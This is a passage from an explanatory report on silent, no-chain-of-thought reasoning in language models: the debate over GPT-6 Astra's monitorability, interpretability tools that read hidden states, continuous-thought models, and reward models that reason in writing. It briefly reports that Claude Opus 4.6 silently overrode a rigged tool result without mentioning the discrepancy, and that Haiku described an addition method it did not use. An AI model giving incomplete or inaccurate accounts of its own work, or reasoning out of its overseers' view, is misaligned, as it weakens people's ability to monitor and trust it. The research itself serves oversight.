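An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is nearly sevenfold. Other estimates for mathematics are somewhat lower than 40 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an AISI figure of 30 minutes, and its own results on competition problems give 15 or 24 minutes, depending on the statistical method. Greenblatt had looked for problems that take a good student between one and ten minutes. If the researchers used his set, a horizon of 15 minutes or more is longer than most of the problems Astra attempted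 would take, so the estimate depends on extrapolation.

By all of these estimates, Astra can do several times as much mathematics without writing out its reasoning as the best models of late 2025 could. The exact multiple is less certain. A student's 40 minutes would also include time spent writing, checking and trying ideas that don't work.

### Pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

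Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, appears to be a major source of no-CoT ability. Developers often measure its success by perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually occur in a text, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) )

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity on that text is 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

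Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without text when the base model has a lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture also help. The researchers link reinforcement learning to a different property, controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out a topic. Training on model-generated text can also increase controllability.

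A model can be able to control what it writes without being able to reason silently, or the reverse. Leaving a step out of the text doesn't show that the model computed it silently, since the model may have reached the answer without that step or got the answer wrong. So the finding about controllability is not evidence that reinforcement learning improves silent reasoning, though it doesn't rule that out.

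In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a writer using the name draganover collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT ability are strongly correlated, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The writer also argues that improving perplexity reliably increases no-CoT ability. A correlation between models can't establish this by itself, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger and to have more layers, any of which could help them reason silently.

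However, a direct effect is plausible because predicting the next token is itself a test without written reasoning. Suppose a story in the training data reads "The meal cost $48, and with a 25% tip she paid $60." To give "60" a high probability, the model has to work out the total before reading it, and the text contains no intermediate steps. Few tokens need such a calculation, but a model that predicts them well will have a slightly lower perplexity.

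If that is how models acquire the ability, much of it may not be internalised reasoning. Ordinary writing often leaves out steps, and a model could learn to fill them in without seeing them. Pretraining data also contain many worked solutions, which may teach the same skill. A high no-CoT score can't show which of these sources the ability came from. Training experiments can, but they used models far smaller than Astra.

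### The dispute over Astra's design

Soon after Astra's release, AI safety researchers said it appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a senior author on the study by Wang, Low and colleagues, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

The argument concerns two separate observations: Astra writes less when it is free to write, and it solves more problems when it can't write at all. The benchmark results support the second observation. An explanation of one may not explain the other.

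Some reports attribute the change to looping, also called recurrent depth. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated both the looping and the hidden reasoning as rumours and questioned whether they were related.

Looping would explain some of Astra's scores rather well, because it lets a model carry out more steps in sequence. Astra's gains were especially large on causal reasoning and grid puzzles, and it made no errors on chained lookups. Even a modest increase in depth could matter. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, doubling the layers from 32 to 64 raises the number of shuffles a network can track from 64 to more than 16,000, although a calculation that can't be split into parallel parts would get only twice as many steps. But Astra's gains could also come from an ordinary network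 with more layers, or from one that makes better use of the layers it has.

In *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) brought up "neuralese", a dense internal code that a model might use in place of English. A looped transformer can still write its chain of thought in ordinary words, with more computation behind each one, so looping doesn't imply neuralese. Reasoning in neuralese is closer to what a continuous-thought model does.

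Better pretraining is the main alternative explanation, and it would account for Astra's improvement on so many kinds of task. Without written reasoning, Astra's score rose by 25 points on graduate-level science questions, which depend on knowledge as well as long chains of steps. Raschka also found that, in ordinary use, it was better than its predecessor in practically every category. Both explanations could be true, since Wang, Low and colleagues found that perplexity and architecture both affect silent reasoning.

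A simpler explanation for Astra's shorter chains of thought is that it makes fewer mistakes. Reasoning models spend many tokens checking their work and starting again, so a model that is right the first time can write less without doing more reasoning out of view. This can't explain the benchmark results, though, because neither Astra nor GPT-5.5 could make written corrections on those tests.

Adding filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 500) after each problem raised Astra's score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. With filler, Astra solved more than half of the problems it had been missing, whereas Opus 4.5 solved only about a tenth of those it had missed. Filler doesn't make a network deeper, so many of Astra's failures without it were not due to a lack of depth. Filler did not help on every task, and on a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered Astra's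 score by 14 points.

None of this shows whether Astra has loops. If it does, OpenAI could measure how much they help by repeating the tests with fewer loops. Training a looped and an unlooped model to the same perplexity and comparing them would be slower but more informative, because it would separate the effect of the architecture from that of better pretraining.

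## What researchers find inside models that reason without text

A benchmark score can show that a model reached the right answer without writing any steps, but not how it did so, so researchers read and alter the model's hidden states. In large ordinary models, they have found unwritten intermediate results that the answer depends on. The evidence is weaker for continuous-thought models, although these were designed to reason without text. On some tasks, their unwritten steps contribute almost nothing.

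### What each tool can prove

If a probe can correctly detect a piece of information, such as which state a city is in, from a network's hidden states on new prompts, then the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the component that turns a model's last hidden state into next-token probabilities and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

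p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm rescales it, W has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If "Texas" has the highest probability halfway through the network, the hidden state resembles one that would make the model write "Texas". But the middle layers may store information in a format that this component can't decode, so a meaningless result is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

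Like the swap of Texas for California, activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as one about Dallas and one about Oakland, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and let that run finish. A patch can put the network into a condition that never arises in normal use, so a changed answer is most convincing as evidence when researchers predicted that exact change.

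The newest tools are language models trained to describe a hidden state in sentences. Their descriptions are much easier to read than a list of tokens, but they can include invented details, so researchers have to check them with other methods.

### The circuit behind the Dallas question

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question with a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that uses 30 million units, called features, to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to the answer.

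In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that pushed the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together promoted "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The California features they swapped in to produce "Sacramento" came from a prompt about Oakland. Swapping in features for places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes took a stronger intervention.

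These results are convincing because each intervention had the specific effect predicted for it. However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. The study shows that a production model can carry out two reasoning steps without writing them out, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

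### A planned rhyme and a sum

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the features missed some plans.

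Haiku also used an unexpected method to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

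The researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its way of adding came from being trained to make correct predictions. It could recite the school method, which appears in many texts, but used a different one when it added silently, so a model that can explain a procedure may not have internalised it.

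The model reuses parts of its silent addition method in other tasks, so the method is more than a store of memorised sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

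### How far ahead hidden states plan

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in models that reason in writing. They trained small networks to take one hidden state from a chain of thought and predict the final answer, the next few tokens or the total length of the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B on 12 tasks, along with a seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks. They expected the smaller model to plan further ahead because of this training and because it reasoned more directly.

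In one task, parity, the model had to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The model counted the digit in writing, and the researchers tried to predict its answer after each count. Their predictions were right about half the time, no better than guessing, until the last count, when accuracy rose above 90%. In another task, the model had to determine whether two points in a set of links were connected. Its answer again became predictable only when it had finished tracing the path.

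This is probably because the network hadn't computed the answer any earlier. Without written reasoning, the models scored close to chance on both tasks, so they couldn't work out the answer silently and plan towards it. The limit on fixed-depth networks can't fully explain these scores, because fixed-depth circuits can count, and parity needs only a count. The models had evidently not learned to do this in one pass.

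On easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, early hidden states did give some indication of the answer. This gist, as the researchers call it, was less accurate than the model's direct answers, but it helped identify which questions needed written reasoning. With these signals, Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought on 16.2% of questions in one common-sense test and 12.4% in a general-knowledge test, with almost no loss of accuracy.

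These results are consistent with the planned rhyme. Choosing "rabbit" takes a simple association, and a poet has to choose the rhyme early because the rest of the line must lead up to it. A model that is about to count digits in writing doesn't need to count them beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how far ahead models plan when they are free to write, which may be less than they could plan if they had to answer at once.

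### Whether continuous thoughts are used

Coconut and CODI models reason in continuous thoughts instead of written steps. Hao and colleagues suggested that this lets Coconut consider several branches of a logic puzzle at once. A simple check is to remove the thoughts and see whether the answers change.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to use six latent thoughts, then made them answer after fewer thoughts at test time. On two logic tests, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers settled. On GSM8K, the Coconut and CODI models did need some of their thoughts.

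Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small and added two comparison models. One followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding its hidden states back in. The other was a Coconut model whose training sometimes jumped to other stages of the schedule.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
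|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Removing the thoughts barely changed accuracy on ProsQA but lowered it substantially on GSM8K, except in the mixed-stage model, which improved. That model had also trained on earlier stages of the schedule, where more of the solution is written out. It may have gone back to writing its steps, since its 39.1% accuracy is close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write them.

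Patching gave a similar picture. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem, then on another with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output:

effect = 1 − (D_patched / D_unpatched)

D is the average difference between the original run's next-token probabilities and those of the other run, with or without the patch. If the patch reduces D from 2 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. On ProsQA, patching the thoughts restored nothing. On GSM8K, patching all the thoughts together restored more than patching any other part of the Coconut and CODI models, including the whole prompt. On arithmetic problems, the answer therefore depends on information in the thoughts.

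But a model can depend on its continuous thoughts without gaining much from them. If a network was only trained to answer after six thoughts, removing them might hurt it even if it could have learned to do without them. To account for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each network to answer immediately, after continuous thoughts, and after written steps. On GSM8K, thoughts changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 percentage points compared with answering immediately, and the two Coconut models gained less than a point. Written steps beat thoughts in all four networks, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

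These results are bad for continuous thoughts, though perhaps not decisive. Learning three modes at once could have made the networks worse at using thoughts. Hao and colleagues, who found larger gains on GSM8K, trained a separate network for each mode. There is less doubt about the logic tests. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's networks, thoughts made no difference to Coconut's accuracy and changed CODI's by at most 0.4 points, so the good scores on these tests probably come from training on written solutions.

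### What the thoughts contain

Where the thoughts do matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them with the logit lens. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus. The top-ranked tokens for successive thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, the minutes spent on sudokus and the total.

To check this on a larger scale, the researchers searched for complete solutions among the ten highest-ranked tokens for each thought, requiring every number to appear before the result that depends on it. They also allowed numbers from the question. They found a correct solution in 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model got right, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. When the models answered incorrectly, they found one in 24% to 36% of cases. To test whether ten tokens per thought would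 match almost any solution, they also searched for solutions borrowed from other problems. Even the best of five borrowed solutions appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for solutions without using the correct one as a guide. If a thought seemed to contain 30 because the model had multiplied 10 by 3, they changed the 10 in the question and checked whether the decoded number changed as it should. For 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers, they found a full solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks. For 67%, they found one in which every step passed all three. These results show that the decoded numbers respond to the question as real intermediate results would, but not that the answer depends on them, which the researchers don't claim.

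In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used the CODI method to train a three-layer transformer on a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. The model multiplies the first number in a list by the second, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50, then repeats this with the result and the next number. For the list 7, 9, 3, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 14, and the second gives 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. Liang and Pan looked inside the model for the intermediate result, which is 14 in this example.

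The logit lens could decode the intermediate result in all six thoughts. The network read the last number in the list from the prompt when it was about to answer, and only then combined it with the intermediate result. To test this, Liang and Pan altered one number in the list, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original hidden state at a single position. When they had altered the second number, restoring the state just before the first thought brought accuracy back to 100%, and restoring the first thought brought it to around 80%. Restoring any one of the later thoughts did not improve accuracy, although the lens could decode the intermediate result there too.

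The network may still use some of the later thoughts despite that failure, because restoring one of them leaves the wrong value in the earlier ones, where the network can still access it. When Liang and Pan instead blocked every source but one, the third or fourth thought alone recovered most of the accuracy.

With three steps, the network formed both intermediate results. With four to 31 steps, researchers could decode only the last one or two, even when they gave the network as many as 20 thoughts. It could still answer many of these problems because taking remainders destroys information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, whatever came before. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all the information, so one of the last few numbers has usually made much of the earlier calculation irrelevant.

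When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead, no multiplier lost information, because 41 is prime. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate results disappeared from the thoughts. The same thing happened on long lists made up entirely of other reversible operations, such as shuffles of cups. So the thoughts worked well on long problems only when the network could discard most of the history.

Liang and Pan also found that the silent results came from learning to write out solutions. The results could still be decoded after they dropped the part of CODI's training that matches the student's hidden states to the teacher's, but not after they also stopped training the network to write solutions. This is direct evidence, though from a very small network, that training on written steps can give rise to silent ones.

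### Why the three studies disagree

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current continuous-thought models mostly carry out processes people can interpret. Aswal and colleagues reply that a readable pattern does not explain how a model works. Both groups tested Coconut and CODI on GSM8K and could decode intermediate results, so they disagree mainly about what counts as proof.

Aswal and colleagues applied the same lens to models without the supposed mechanism, which is feeding hidden states back in. On GSM8K, the model with placeholder tokens matched the known intermediate results more often than CODI did, although it was much less accurate. On ProsQA, it showed the same search-like pattern that Hao and colleagues had seen in Coconut. The supposed mechanism therefore can't be what produces these patterns.

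The comparison with the placeholder model doesn't rule out silent reasoning in general, because that model could also be computing intermediate results silently, in parallel across its extra positions. Finding those results there does count against the claim that continuous thoughts have a special role. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison with borrowed solutions tests whether the lens would find a solution in any set of hidden states. Neither comparison shows that the decoded numbers cause the answer. Aswal and colleagues' patching comes closer, but it replaced whole thoughts, so it can't show whether the decodable part was responsible for the effect.

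Aswal and colleagues also argue that thoughts have some influence even on ProsQA, because the model's answers sometimes changed when they amplified the most sensitive parts of its thoughts by a large factor. This shows that the thoughts can influence the answer, but removing the same parts left accuracy unchanged, so those parts evidently matter little in normal use.

Liang and Pan's results look different mostly because every step of their task needs the previous result. In the crossword problem, the network can compute 30 and 40 independently and then add them. Liang and Pan's main model also had only three layers, compared with 12 in GPT-2 Small, which may explain why it stopped tracking the steps so early.

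### Unwritten steps in frontier models

Researchers have since repeated experiments like the Dallas swap on much larger models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, an improved logit lens:

p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Each layer has its own J, a table of numbers that records how a small change in one of that layer's hidden states affects, on average over a thousand prompts, the last layer's states at the same and later positions. J corrects for differences in format between layers, so the lens can pick out words the model is disposed to output, now or later.

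Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" in its middle layers. When researchers replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this made the new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate item took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" representation already contained some trace of "8".

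Opus 4.5 also did the steps of a longer calculation in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at progressively deeper layers. Patching confirmed that each value affected the answer at the depth where it appeared.

The same study gives an unusually clear example of a model representing information without using it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, because it was using another representation of the language that the lens did not pick up.

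Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. On GSM8K, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps. Writing out the steps seems to replace some of the computation that otherwise happens in these hidden states.

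In one experiment in this study, which concerned learned reasons rather than calculations, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although it had not been trained on the better behaviour itself. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. So a principle that a model has learned to state can affect its behaviour even when the model doesn't state it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model was applying a reason or had just become more disposed to be honest.

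The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the network. The readings can also mislead, and Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which they suggested a strategy that interventions did not support.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate hidden states into whole sentences. One language model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original state h and the reconstruction:

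loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(description)‖²

Once trained, the systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states. But the training rewards descriptions only for helping to reconstruct those states, and many contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

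Anthropic used these translators when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translators' descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem.

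The researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related changes. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states and added the difference between the two to the model's state at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The company also used translators in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. By late 2026, these methods were being used on production models, mainly to suggest explanations that researchers then tested case by case. The three studies of continuous-thought models used networks of about a billion parameters or fewer, trained with written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that decoding thoughts into words may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, because that training would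 do less to keep their thoughts close to language.

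## What written reasoning adds to a reward model

Reward models offer a practical test of unwritten reasoning because developers can train similar models that do or don't write before giving a verdict. Those that don't write score about one to six percentage points lower overall. The gap is much wider on mathematics and code, but models that don't write do better on some other tasks. A gain from writing doesn't prove that the text itself helped, because models that write also use more computation and may learn from richer data.

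Most of these comparisons use RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it picks the better one, so guessing scores 50%. The categories are ordinary chat, "Chat Hard" (where the difference between the answers is subtle), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code).

### Writing a critique before the score

Ankner and colleagues train their Critique-out-Loud models, which write a critique before scoring an answer, in three steps. First, Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, writes a critique of every answer in the training data, and the future reward model learns to produce such critiques. The reward model then writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the originals. Finally, the researchers add a scalar head and train the model to score each answer after reading its own critique. The loss for each pair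 is

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻) ) + λ × critique loss

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, except that the score r also depends on a critique. The second term, weighted by λ, preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

Reward models that write a critique before scoring were more accurate on RewardBench than scalar models built from the same base models, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 with 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers. The chosen answers beat another model's answers 1.84 percentage points more often at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the same design to models that handle images as well as text, with critiques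 based on human annotations.

Replacing the original critiques was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar head on the 405B model's critiques instead, it learned to score from critiques unlike the ones it would receive in use, and accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger one. The smaller model's drop was greater than its whole gain from writing critiques.

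### Training a judge to reason at length

Newer reward models write much longer reasoning and have no scalar head. They read a question with two answers, compare the answers in writing, and name the better one. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in two stages.

The first stage is distillation. A stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives a pair of answers and the correct verdict, then writes reasoning that justifies the verdict. The reward model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict from about 8,700 such examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model writes its own reasoning about further pairs. It receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and a penalty keeps it close to its starting behavior. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of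 the reasoning, so it also reinforces correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons.

The prompt tells RM-R1 to decide first whether the task is reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a list of criteria, weights them, and applies them. When asked to compare two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected the list that included vision loss, which it called atypical. A version trained without distillation preferred that list because it was clear and well organised. The critique RM-R1 wrote is presented as a showcase example, but it was partly wrong, because vision problems are a known complication of the disease.

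On RewardBench, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, adding the instructions about task types and criteria raised it to 90.8%, and adding distillation raised it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but reinforcement learning accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) leaves out the distillation stage, so its training data contain no examples of how to reason about a verdict. Its models learn by reinforcement learning from about 420,000 pairs, with the same reward of +1 or −1. GPT-4o labeled the preferred response in some pairs, and others consist of a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem with a known answer. The base models had already learned to reason at length from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning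 only had to adapt that ability to judging.

For comparison, the same project trained DirectJudge from the same base model on the same data, but DirectJudge gives its verdict immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on RewardBench.

| Category | 7B, verdict only | 7B, with reasoning | 32B, verdict only | 32B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
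| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

How much a reward model gains from written reasoning depends heavily on the test. Written reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and code, but its effect elsewhere was mixed, and the larger model lost four points on Chat Hard. Chen and colleagues also found almost no difference on RewardBench, where a model trained only on verdicts scored 90.9% and RM-R1, which writes out its reasoning, scored 91.4%. The difference was larger on RM-Bench (75.4% against 79.1%) and RMB (65.9% against 73.0%).

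### The same model with thinking on and off

A comparison can also keep the judge's training the same and vary only whether it thinks in writing. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, none specially trained as judges, with thinking mode on and off. They gave the models every RewardBench pair in both orders, so favouring the first answer couldn't raise the scores.

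| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B | on | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B | off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B | on | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B | off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B | on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Writing out the reasoning helped most on ordinary chat for the smallest model and on reasoning tasks for the other two, although the study describes the gap as consistently largest on Chat Hard. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains on reasoning and Chat Hard were nearly equal. The smallest model did no better than guessing on Chat Hard and safety, with or without written reasoning, so writing it out can't make up for a model being too weak for the task.

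Thinking rarely turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On reasoning tasks, the 4B model was right only with thinking on in 16.6% of cases, and only with thinking off in 1.7%. On Chat Hard, the figures were 22.5% and 4.0%. Thinking also made verdicts more stable. Swapping the order of the answers left the 4B model's verdict unchanged 91% of the time with thinking and 83% without. With thinking, its verdicts also changed less often when a teacher model made the worse answer longer.

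Safety was an exception, with thinking adding less than four points at any model size. A written rubric helped more, raising the non-thinking 4B model's score from 84.2% to 95.3%. This makes sense if the right verdict depends on a policy about what to refuse, which a model can't work out by thinking longer.

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking took 1.3 to 2.9 times as much computation as not thinking, although the ratio reached 4.3 for the smallest model on reasoning tasks. The increase is modest partly because both modes have to read the question and both answers. Waiting time grows far more, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) timed reward models on the same hardware. A 7B scalar model took 0.015 seconds per example, and the 7B version of RM-R1 took 5.1 seconds, about 340 times as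 long.

The comparison between the two modes is imperfect because Qwen3 can still write an explanation with thinking off, as it did on competition problems. The lower scores with thinking off may therefore reflect less written reasoning rather than none.

### Strong scalar models

Some scalar models beat reasoning ones on RewardBench. A 27-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork project scored 94.3%, against 91.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model in *Reward Reasoning Model*. The Skywork model nearly matched the reasoning model even on mathematics and code. Jiao and colleagues compared more models on several tests. Their own model reasons in two turns, first picking the few criteria that matter most for the example, such as factual accuracy, and then rereading the answers with those criteria in mind.

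| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | scalar | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.3% | not given |
| INF-ORM 70B | scalar | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 0.25 |
| RM-R1 7B | reasoning | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 5.1 |
| RM-R1 32B | reasoning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 10.3 |
| Two-turn model 14B | reasoning | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% | 15.9 |

The 70B scalar model was more accurate than the smallest RM-R1 model on all three tests and 20 times as fast. So a developer with a fixed budget may do better with a large model that doesn't write out its reasoning than with a small one that does. But the larger reasoning models scored much higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without being influenced by style.

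The Skywork 27B model did much worse when it had to recognise correct answers to new problems. Given 32 candidate answers to each problem in a mathematics set called MATH, it picked a correct one 56% of the time, while the 32B model from *Reward Reasoning Model* did so 90% of the time. In a related test with pairs of solutions, a version of the Skywork model chose the correct one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, though it had scored 98% on RewardBench's reasoning category. If it had been silently checking the mathematics in RewardBench, it should have done better than chance on the pairs. More likely, the better answers in RewardBench differ from the worse ones in ways a model can spot without checking the mathematics.

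These models differ in size, base model, training data and whether they write out their reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing. The comparison does show that a high RewardBench score is weak evidence of silent reasoning.

### What a single line of reasoning can lose

A judge that gives its score as a token also assigns probabilities to the scores it didn't choose. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked models to score answers from 1 to 9 and compared two ways of reading the result. One takes the most likely score. The other takes the average:

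average score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7. But their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6, so the judge slightly prefers A.

When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers without writing any reasoning, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, favoured the better answer in about 69% of those pairs, so the probabilities held information that the single score left out.

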